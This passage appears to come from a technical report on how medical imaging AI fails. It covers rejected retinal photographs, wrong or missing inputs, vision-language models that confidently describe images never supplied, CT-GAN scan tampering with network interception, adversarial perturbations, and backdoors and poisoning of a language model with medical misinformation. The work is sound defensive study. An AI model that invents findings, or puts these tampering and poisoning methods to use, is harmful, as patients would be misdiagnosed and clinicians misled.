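Clinic staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. Editing is risky because brightening a dark photograph may get it past the quality check without adding the detail the camera failed to record.

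Before the trial, a specialist would have looked at the photograph remotely. With the AI, patients whose photographs were poor had to travel instead. Google's researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records and referred only the patients who needed it.

### Rejection rates in later deployments

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who checked every image detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye, so the figures do not cover the worst inputs.

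The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for poor eyesight or unreadable images. The system rejected 8% to 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that the study had no proven solution for slow connections or for operator and camera problems.

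Three more recent studies compare an AI's quality check with human judgement. Brant, Singh and colleagues sampled images from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu, where Google's system had screened more than 600,000 patients (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues ran two commercial products, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on patients at a German diabetes centre without widening their pupils (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, 2025). *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers a community health centre in Moga, India.

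| Place | Sample | Rejected by the AI | Unreadable to human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 4,537 images | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Germany (IDx-DR) | 1,716 patients | 438 (25.5%) | 401 (23.4%) |
| Moga | 686 eyes | 4 (0.6%) | 50 (7.3%) |

In Tamil Nadu, the AI rejected at least 351 images that the graders could read, because Google had set the quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy. The German ophthalmologists found nearly as many patients' images unreadable as IDx-DR did, which suggests that the photographs were the main problem there. In Moga, the software instead accepted images of 46 of the 50 eyes that the graders could not read.

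Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader called 105 images unreadable, but the other two both accepted 30 of them.

In Tamil Nadu, the AI rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of images from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect the difference comes from clouding in the eye and pupils that did not widen fully. Of the 50 unreadable eyes in Moga, 21 had a cataract, a clouded lens that may itself need treatment. An unreadable photograph can therefore be a reason to examine the patient, and software that accepts it and reports no retinopathy hides that reason.

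### Types of improper input

Blurred photographs are only one type of improper input:

| Type | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable image | A dark or blurred retinal photograph | Image-quality score |
| Wrong body part or view | A knee X-ray sent to a chest model | Header rule or a program that recognises views |
| Wrong modality | An MR image sent to a CT model | Header rule |
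| Inverted greyscale | A chest X-ray with black bones and white lungs | Header rule or brightness test |
| Wrong header data | An abdominal scan labelled as a chest scan | Comparison of the header with the image |
| Missing slices | A CT series that lost ten slices in transfer | Slice positions |
| Patient outside the indicated age range | A child's X-ray sent to a model for adults | Header rule |

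A preprocessing error can invert an image's greyscale. A field in the DICOM header specifies whether low pixel values stand for black or white, and a program that ignores it may give the model a negative of the image. A radiologist's viewing software usually follows the field, so the image looks normal to the radiologist.

Missing slices can be just as hard to notice. If ten slices of a liver scan are missing and the tumour was in them, the model may outline the rest of the liver correctly and report no tumour.

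A scan can also be unsuitable even when its modality label is right. De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, reviewed leading models for outlining tumours and other treatment targets. All the models used high-quality diagnostic scans, and none used cone-beam CT, a lower-quality type of scan often taken on the treatment machine. A cone-beam scan can have the same modality code in its header as an ordinary CT scan, so a rule that accepts every CT would let it through.

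Stogiannos and colleagues add foreign objects and rotated images to the list of problems that appear only in daily use. They also note that many manufacturers do not publish the intended use of their products, so clinics can't tell which patients and scans to exclude. Some vision-language models, which accept both text and images, answer even when given no image, the most extreme improper input.

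### How often headers are wrong

A rule that reads the header works only if the header is correct. In 2002, Güld and colleagues checked four CT and MR scanners at the university hospital in Aachen. Only one filled in the body-part field, and about 15% of its entries were wrong. Technicians sometimes chose a scanning protocol meant for another body part because it gave a better picture, and the scanner copied that protocol's body part into the header.

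A rule relying on this field could therefore reject about one in seven valid scans and would also admit some scans of the wrong body part. The Aachen figure is old and comes from one scanner, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. A clinic can measure its own rate by comparing a few hundred headers with their images. The failure reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collects also include problems with acquiring data.

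Data in eye clinics may be even less standardized. Yuan and Lee wrote in 2022 that ophthalmology had no communications standard for exchanging retinal images and clinical data.

### How an input gate works

An input gate is a set of automatic checks that determine whether an image reaches the diagnostic model. It makes sense to start with the checks that are most specific and need the least computation.

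Header rules for a model that finds liver tumours might require a CT scan of the abdomen, an adult patient, and evenly spaced slices no thicker than 3 mm. If a scan breaks a rule, the software can show staff which one, and they can often correct the problem.

A small neural network then scores the image's quality. Its developers train it on images that people have sorted into readable and unreadable ones. The module in *Deep-Learning-Based Pre-Diagnosis Assessment Module for Retinal Photographs* (Yuen, Ran and colleagues, 2021) assesses both the quality and the field of view of a retinal photograph. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, two ophthalmology fellows labelled the training images and counted an image as readable only if the whole optic disc was visible. The network learns the definition its labellers used, including any disagreement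 in how they applied it.

The threshold for the quality score matters as much as the score itself. RetCAD scores image quality from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting images below 25. A German ophthalmologist rated the quality of images from 260 eyes, and those rated uninterpretable had an average RetCAD score of 32. The recommended threshold would therefore accept a typical image that a specialist could not interpret.

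If the quality check runs on the camera or a nearby computer, staff can retake a bad photograph while the patient is still there. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* describes a product used in Liberia that checks image quality and makes the diagnosis offline, so a slow connection cannot delay either step.

**Out-of-distribution detection.** A sharp photograph with a correct header can still be unlike anything in the training data. The diagnostic network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space. The detector measures how far a new image lies from the cloud of points formed by the training images.

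A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, which takes the shape of the cloud into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average of the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

Suppose there are only two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Images at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the average. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first image but 8.9 for the second, because the training images almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. If the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.45 would accept 95% of images like those in the training data. It would accept the image at (2, 2) and flag the one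 at (2, −2).

A large distance means that an image is unusual, not that the diagnosis is wrong. A valid scan of a patient with a rare disease may be far from the cloud, while a slightly blurred image may be close to it and still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Benchmarks on medical images show the same weakness. In 2020, Cao and colleagues compared detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The detectors did well on some types of improper image but failed to recognise improper images that were close to the training data. In 2023, Anthony and Kamnitsas tested detection on unusual images, including chest X-rays with pacemakers. They found that the best network layer for measuring an image's distance from the training data depended on what was unusual about the image, and they recommended using several detectors at different depths of the network.

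A larger benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, followed in 2025. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on three groups of medical datasets and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images. A vendor's claim that its detector does well on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work in a clinic.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if improper inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are improper, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of the proper ones:

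| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Proper images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All images | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. Staff who find nothing wrong five times out of six may begin to dismiss the alarms without looking.

If 20% of images are improper, roughly as in the Thai clinics, 83% of the same detector's alarms are correct. At the Bern table's rate of 0.02%, about 1 in 260 alarms is correct.

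If 1% of images are improper, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of proper images for half of its alarms to be correct. A higher distance threshold could achieve this, but the detector would then miss more improper images. For rare but obvious errors, such as an MR image sent to a CT model, a rule that checks the image header is usually better because it seldom flags a correctly labelled scan.

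### Rejecting or accepting a poor image

The German study offers a direct comparison of the two policies. IDx-DR gives no result if the image quality is too low, whereas RetCAD gives a score for every image it receives, even when it recommends rejection. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated what would happen if the clinic referred everyone with a positive result or no result. They also tested RetCAD with a much lower referral threshold, 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 5:

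| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, standard threshold | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred, of 1,716 | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases missed, of 134 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

IDx-DR missed fewer severe cases than RetCAD at its standard threshold, but 571 of its 900 referrals were patients without a result, because their images were poor or staff could not get all of them. With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and needed 134 fewer referrals. A clinic may therefore be able to accept poor images if it refers patients on weaker signs of disease. However, the researchers chose and tested this threshold on the same patients, and differences between the two products may have affected the results as much as the handling of poor images did.

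The safety of a rejection also depends on what happens to the patient next. Among the patients whose images were sampled in Tamil Nadu, the system would have referred everyone with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. That result relied on a rule that refers any patient with an unreadable eye, and it assumes that patients act on the referral. If referrals for missing results are not counted, IDx-DR detected 53% of all the German patients with more than mild retinopathy, compared with 90% of those whose images it could analyse.

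Most patients with unreadable images do not have advanced disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had unreadable images. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* examined the records of 799 American patients who had an eye examination within a year of an unreadable image. Severe or proliferative retinopathy appeared in 3.2% of them, similar to the 3.7% among readable images in Tamil Nadu, so an unreadable image is no reason to assume that the patient is healthy.

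For a patient with advanced disease, rejecting a poor image is safer only if the patient is more likely to attend the follow-up than the model is to detect the disease in that image. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people and rejects the images of 2,000, of whom 64 (3.2%) have advanced disease. If 60% of the 64 attend the follow-up, 26 remain undiagnosed. If the clinic had accepted the images, 13 would remain undiagnosed if the model detected 80% of the cases, and 38 if it detected only 40%. Retaking the image during the same visit, with drops if necessary, avoids much of this dilemma.

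### Scoring plausible outputs and rejected images

The Bern team's D of 3 means that only 0.5% of faulty outputs go unnoticed. This is believable when a PET/CT model receives an MR image and draws an organ's outline across empty air, but much less so for a screening result, because a report of "no retinopathy" looks the same whether the photograph was sharp or blurred. A liver outline can also look complete when the slices with the tumour are missing.

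Someone who looks at the original image might still notice the problem. Thai nurses saw each photograph, and in the later study a specialist did too. At the diabetes clinics in Tamil Nadu, patients had only a photograph and the AI's grading, not a full eye examination, so a wrong all-clear could easily go unnoticed. A severity of 8 also seems justified, because about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years (Brant et al.).

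These scores are illustrations, and the last two rows use the invented clinic above:

| Improper input | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern table: output looks wrong | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Plausible but wrong output | 2 | 8 | 10 | 160 |
| Rejected image, patient makes an extra journey | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Rejected image, patient with advanced disease does not attend | 6 | 8 | 10 | 480 |

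The plausible output has more than five times the RPN of the obvious one, even though both have the same occurrence score. An O of 2 may also be too low for retinal photography. In Moga, the AI accepted 6.7% of all eyes even though human graders could not read them, but it may have given wrong results for far fewer.

A better model would not help patients who don't attend their follow-up appointments. The clinic could lower D for this failure by listing everyone whose image was rejected and calling those who miss their appointment.

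## Missing and mismatched images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model, which replies in text, can run without an image, whereas the retinal software in the Thai clinics always received a photograph, even if it was a poor one. The radiology software companies Aidoc and Harrison.ai are developing tools that draft whole reports. If an image failed to reach such a tool, the tool might still produce a report.

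### How a report can come from text alone

A single-purpose classifier's first layer multiplies pixel values by weights, so the program stops with an error if it receives no pixel values. A completely black image would not cause an error, since zeros are valid pixel values, but the classifier would return only a score.

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for text tokens (words and word fragments). The language model receives the image and text tokens as one sequence and writes its reply one token at a time. Without an image, the sequence is shorter but still valid input, so the model can still reply.

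The language model may also be able to write a report before it has any connection to images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes Harrison.ai's model for X-rays and mammograms. The company first trained a language model on radiology reports and connected the image encoder later.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why further training doesn't necessarily make the model depend on the image. Training minimises a loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For the best possible model that ignores the image and the best that uses it, the losses differ by

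H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image V. The difference is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question.

Suppose a model is always asked whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and 5% of the training X-rays do. A model that ignores the X-rays and always gives a probability of 5% has a loss of 0.29 bits, while a perfect reader has a loss of 0. If half of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a model that ignored them would have a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore does less to make a model use the image when a finding is rare.

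Ordinary training data also contain no missing or wrong images, so the model doesn't learn to decline to answer. Fine-tuning can make this worse. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on questions with the correct images. The share of blank or wrong images that it treated as the right ones rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. A company that adapts a general model to radiology using only correctly matched images and reports could get the same result.

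Report-writing models similarly refer to earlier scans that do not exist. Radiologists often write that a finding is unchanged since the last examination. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained on such reports without the earlier scans mention previous examinations even for patients who never had one.

### Benchmark scores without the images

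Microsoft researchers tested how much well-known models depend on images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, which pair a short case description with one or more images. They removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and looked separately at 175 that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. For 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which thereby became the correct answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

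| Model | 743 questions, with image | Without | 175 questions, with image | Without | 40 questions, original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

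Random guessing would score 20%, so most models did much better than chance on questions that supposedly required the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the safest response but counts as an error on a benchmark.

Much of GPT-5's score without images came from the answer options. It fell from 37.7% to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. A reporting tool has no list of options to choose from, so these scores are a poor guide to how often it would guess a diagnosis correctly.

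After the images were swapped, GPT-5 switched to the new correct answer at least 35% of the time, so Gu and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that the models fail to revise their answers. GPT-5 scored 83.3% before the swap and 51.7% after it. A model with the same initial score that ignored the images would repeat its answers and score at most 16.7% after the swap. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

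In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, the Italian team of Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) found smaller losses for most models when they replaced the images in 60 medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 82.8% to 77.2% and Gemini 2.0's from 83.7% to 81.3%. In one question, the text described a brown, rough, slowly growing patch on an elderly man's skin, and GPT-4o correctly diagnosed a harmless growth without the picture. This was a reasonable inference from the text, but GPT-4o justified it by citing small pore-like openings, which Felizzi and colleagues list as a feature of the picture but not of the text.

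*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), a Stanford study, tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that answers 70% of such questions correctly with the images would keep 71% of that accuracy (50/70) by guessing at random without them.

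On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them. Guessing at random would score 20%, so the model was 24 points above chance with the text alone, and adding the images raised its score by 17.5 points.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions. On a held-out test, it beat all the large models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote the questions and answers.

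They propose removing every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. This eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, but three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It removed 61% of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% they calculated for random guessing. The rule therefore discards many questions that require the image.

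In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, images raised accuracy by only 1 point on a set of difficult medical questions, but by 36 points on chest X-ray questions and 77 points on questions about scanned documents.

Results from Harrison.ai also suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate the ability to read images. On multiple-choice diagnosis questions, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B scored 79.3%, close to the 82.0% of the company's own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. When the models had to describe abnormal X-rays in their own words, GPT-5.4 averaged 44.6 points out of 125, MedGemma 21.7 and Harrison.Rad 63.5. Harrison.ai designed this simulated radiology exam and used a language model to mark it, so its own model's lead is weak evidence, but these choices less easily explain the gap between the two question formats.

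### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

For a hospital, a model's response to a missing image matters more than its benchmark score. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

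In one example, GPT-5 wrote a structured chest X-ray report that described clear lungs and a normal-sized heart and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on a nonexistent brain MRI.

The wording of the request had a large effect. When it included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat interfaces detected missing images more often than their developer APIs did, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as 1 largely removed this advantage. A reporting tool might well send both the instruction and the attachment count automatically.

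To find out which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about each of five types of medical image 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total.

Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models questions with the wrong image, which was either black, from another field, or a different image of the same kind. Before any extra training, the models treated 45% to 88% of these images as if they were the right ones. A language model identified these cases from the answers. In a check against human labels, only about 60% of the cases it had counted were real, so the true rates are probably lower.

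They then trained the models to decline such images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Image supplied | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Different image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A department with 200 X-rays a day would get about 30 needless refusals. The training also helped least when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

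Vision-language models can report findings that aren't there even when they receive the image. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five out of six models described abnormalities when given a normal chest X-ray.

### What a reporting tool would do after a failed transfer

These experiments strongly support the claim that benchmark scores overstate visual ability, although the size of the effect varies widely between benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence that a deployed reporting tool would invent findings after a failed image transfer, because the researchers sent questions directly to the models, whereas the model in a product has other software around it.

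In the pipelines described in the first section, the arrival of a study triggers the AI. If no files arrive, the routing software has no header to match, and the model doesn't start. If a file arrives damaged, the program that reads its pixels will probably stop with an error. A fixed pipeline like this would therefore catch the simplest failures before the model runs, unless its programmers let it continue after an error.

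Other failures could go undetected, such as a preprocessing error that turns the image black or the loss of one of two chest views. Another patient's X-ray is especially hard to detect, because a request to describe a chest X-ray fits any chest X-ray. The model could describe the image accurately and still produce a report that is wrong for the patient.

Text supplied with an image can make an invented report more convincing. Harrison.ai's tool also receives the patient's history, earlier images and earlier reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). If the new image were missing, a model given these inputs could repeat findings from an earlier report and describe them as unchanged.

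The radiologist would usually still have the real image, since the archive keeps its own copy, and could fairly easily reject a stroke that the model invented. An invented normal report is more dangerous because it is correct for every healthy patient and because readers often miss what the AI leaves out, as the mammography experiments showed.

On the Bern scale, losing an image in one of every 5,000 studies has an O of 2. If the tool then drafts a normal report, S is 8 and D could be 10, for an RPN of 160 (2 × 8 × 10). If the software detects the missing image and withholds the draft, the radiologist writes the report unaided, and the RPN is 4 (2 × 2 × 1). These scores are illustrative because nobody has published how often these image transfers fail.

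### How close the tools are to clinical use

In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted breakthrough designation to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its reporting tool in November 2026. The designation gives a device priority in review but does not clear it for sale. Harrison.ai describes its tool as investigational and says that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation.

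The company also says that draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. It plans to have a radiologist review, edit and approve every report. For a hazard analysis, it would be more useful to know how often radiologists correct wrong drafts when working at that speed.

### Checks for a report-drafting tool

Immediately before calling the model, the software should verify that every expected image is present, that the patient number matches the request and that the pixel values vary as they would in a real X-ray. An earlier check would miss images that preprocessing later loses or blanks. The software can also count the image tokens in the final sequence.

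Before installation, the clinic should run the tool with no image and with a black one, using realistic histories and earlier reports. It has to test the product itself, with the vendor's instructions to the model, because the model may behave more cautiously in a chat window. Passing this test doesn't show that the tool can handle wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to decline only black images, it declined all of them but still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images.

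The clinic should therefore also keep the text the same and change the image. If it replaces a normal X-ray with one that shows a collapsed lung, the draft should change to match. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image, because a mirage cannot be observed directly from the output alone when an image is present. This comparison works best on abnormal X-rays, because a correct report on a healthy patient may be identical to an invented one.

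The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Mall and colleagues gave Harrison.Rad 1.5 one of the first X-rays ever taken, a hand from the 1890s, and an unusual question. The model's confidence score was 0.76, compared with just over 0.80 for ordinary cases. Any threshold that rejected the old X-ray would be within a few hundredths of the scores for ordinary cases.

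## Deliberately altered images: a CT tampering experiment

The unreadable photographs and missing images in the last two cases were accidents, but someone can also alter a scan on purpose to cause a wrong diagnosis. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how convincing such a forgery can be. They wrote a program that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them, and had radiologists and a detection model read the results. A nodule is a small round growth. Most under 8 mm are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer.

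### How the program alters a scan

The program uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One network produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which forces the first to make better fakes. Mirsky and colleagues trained one GAN to add cancer, using nodules at least 10 mm wide, and another to remove it, using harmless specks under 3 mm. Each GAN learned to fill a blank cube in the scan with tissue that fits its surroundings. The program changes only a small part of the patient's real scan.

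Inserted tissue needs to fit its surroundings to be convincing. When Mirsky and colleagues used a simpler program to paste real nodules into ten healthy scans, a radiologist recognised all ten as fakes because the pasted tissue cut across airways or had the wrong texture. The radiologist also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes.

The attack did not require unusual resources even in 2019. The training data came from 888 scans that anyone can download, and each pair of networks took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

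### What the radiologists and the detection model reported

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. They first read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them, and spent about ten minutes on each. The detection model had won a lung cancer competition in 2017. These are the readings that reported cancer:

| Scans | Radiologists | Detection model |
|---|---|---|
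| 30 with nodules added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with nodules removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists and the model were almost always right about genuine scans, but almost always wrong about the patient when a scan had been altered. Mirsky and colleagues say in their summary that the radiologists called 94% of the patients with removed nodules healthy and that the model misdiagnosed every altered scan. Their detailed counts give slightly lower figures of 90% for the radiologists and 56 of 60 scans for the model.

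The radiologists agreed that a third of the patients with added nodules needed surgery or a biopsy immediately, and that all of these patients needed some follow-up. One radiologist noticed some noise where a nodule had been, but the others noticed nothing odd.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. The radiologists still misdiagnosed scans with added nodules in 9 of 15 readings (60%) and scans with removed nodules in 13 of 15 (87%). Mirsky and colleagues also report averages of 70% and 90%, apparently because these include the model, which a warning cannot help. With only 15 readings, the true rate for added nodules could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

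Removed nodules are harder to detect because they leave nothing to examine. The warned radiologists recognised only two of 30 places where the program had removed a nodule, and they wrongly suspected a removal in five of 23 untouched places. Their suspicions of a removal were wrong more often than right. A general warning could do harm if it leads staff to doubt genuine scans.

Three readers are also a small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not change the results, because the radiologists and the model agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement shows that the forgeries affected these readers in the same way, but a chest specialist with 20 years of experience might do better. Radiologists often also have an earlier scan for comparison. If a 14 mm nodule appeared within weeks or a known one vanished, they would have reason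 to repeat the scan.

### A test in a working hospital

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans. They connected a device to the radiology department's network and intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, with more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was not common practice. The test covered only one hospital, but the supplier's answer suggests that the weakness was widespread at the time.

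### Detection methods and newer generators

Forensic software can often detect an edited photograph because editing disrupts the camera's characteristic noise. When Mirsky and colleagues tried such a method on their altered CT scans, it did not work without adaptation because CT reconstruction changes the noise. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares detectors for medical images. A detector trained on known forgeries may recognise only the traces of the program that made them.

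In 2024, Grabovski, Mirsky and colleagues avoided this problem with a detector that learns what genuine scans look like and flags deviations. On CT and MRI scans, its average AUC was 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for earlier methods of this kind. It did better on removals, which the radiologists had found harder, so it could complement human readers.

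The detector would still be a poor routine check. Mirsky and colleagues cite 79 million CT scans a year in the United States. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 790,000 false alarms a year, and nobody knows whether any of the scans would be forged. Running the detector makes more sense when a scan contradicts the patient's other results.

Image generators have improved a lot since 2019. GenerateCT, which Hamamci and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces an entire chest CT from a written description. A wholly synthetic scan is of little use for deceiving doctors about a particular patient, because the ribs and old scars would not match the patient's earlier images. But newer generators can also fill in part of an existing image, as CT-GAN does, and there is little reason to expect their forgeries to be easier to spot than CT-GAN's.

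### Perturbations aimed at the model alone

An attacker can also leave the anatomy as it is and change the pixels just enough to mislead the model. The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest ways to make one:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ C(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the model's output, y is the correct answer, and C is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient ∇ₓC shows how the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so the attack makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. Developers also use a gradient in training, but they use it to reduce the loss by adjusting the model's weights, which the attacker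 leaves unchanged.

A simple model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 × 512 slice by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the products. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.004, about one grey level on an ordinary screen. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 262,144 × 0.001 × 0.004, or about 1.05. If the model converts the sum to a probability with the usual logistic function, this raises a probability of 38% to 63%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by 0.002, about 500 times less.

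In a preprint, Mercolli and colleagues trained a U-Net to outline the liver, using CT images from 131 patients with liver tumours. Its Dice coefficient on unaltered test images was 0.857. (The Dice coefficient is twice the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.) They then altered a test image with the fast gradient sign method. The change was hardly visible, but the outline became clearly worse. They show only one altered image and give no Dice coefficient for it, so the example shows that such failures exist but not how severe they usually are.

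Researchers disagree about why networks have this weakness. One explanation that Mercolli and colleagues cite is that training keeps networks close to linear, like the simple model above. Another is that robustness to such changes conflicts with accuracy on ordinary images.

The method requires the gradient, so the attacker must know the model's structure and weights, which vendors rarely disclose. However, an adversarial example built for one model often works on others, so an attacker could build it on a substitute model.

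An adversarial perturbation is invisible to a radiologist but leaves the liver recognizable, so the radiologist will notice if the model's outline of it runs through the stomach. When CT-GAN removes a nodule, it is missing from both the scan the radiologist reads and the model's input. In the Bern fault tree, an adversarial example causes only the faulty AI output, whereas CT-GAN also keeps the physician from noticing the error.

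That advantage depends on the radiologist examining the image properly, which is less likely if the perturbation leaves a tumour unmarked, as the mammography experiment showed.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the images or labels a model learns from. Relabelling cancers as healthy tissue could make the model worse in general, which ordinary testing might reveal. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model malfunctions only when the input contains a certain trigger. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network that classified road signs normally but labelled stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

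In 2025, Alber and colleagues poisoned a language model by replacing just 0.001% of its training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to make harmful medical statements, but it did as well on standard medical benchmarks as a model trained on clean text. This experiment used text rather than images, but tools that draft radiology reports also learn from text.

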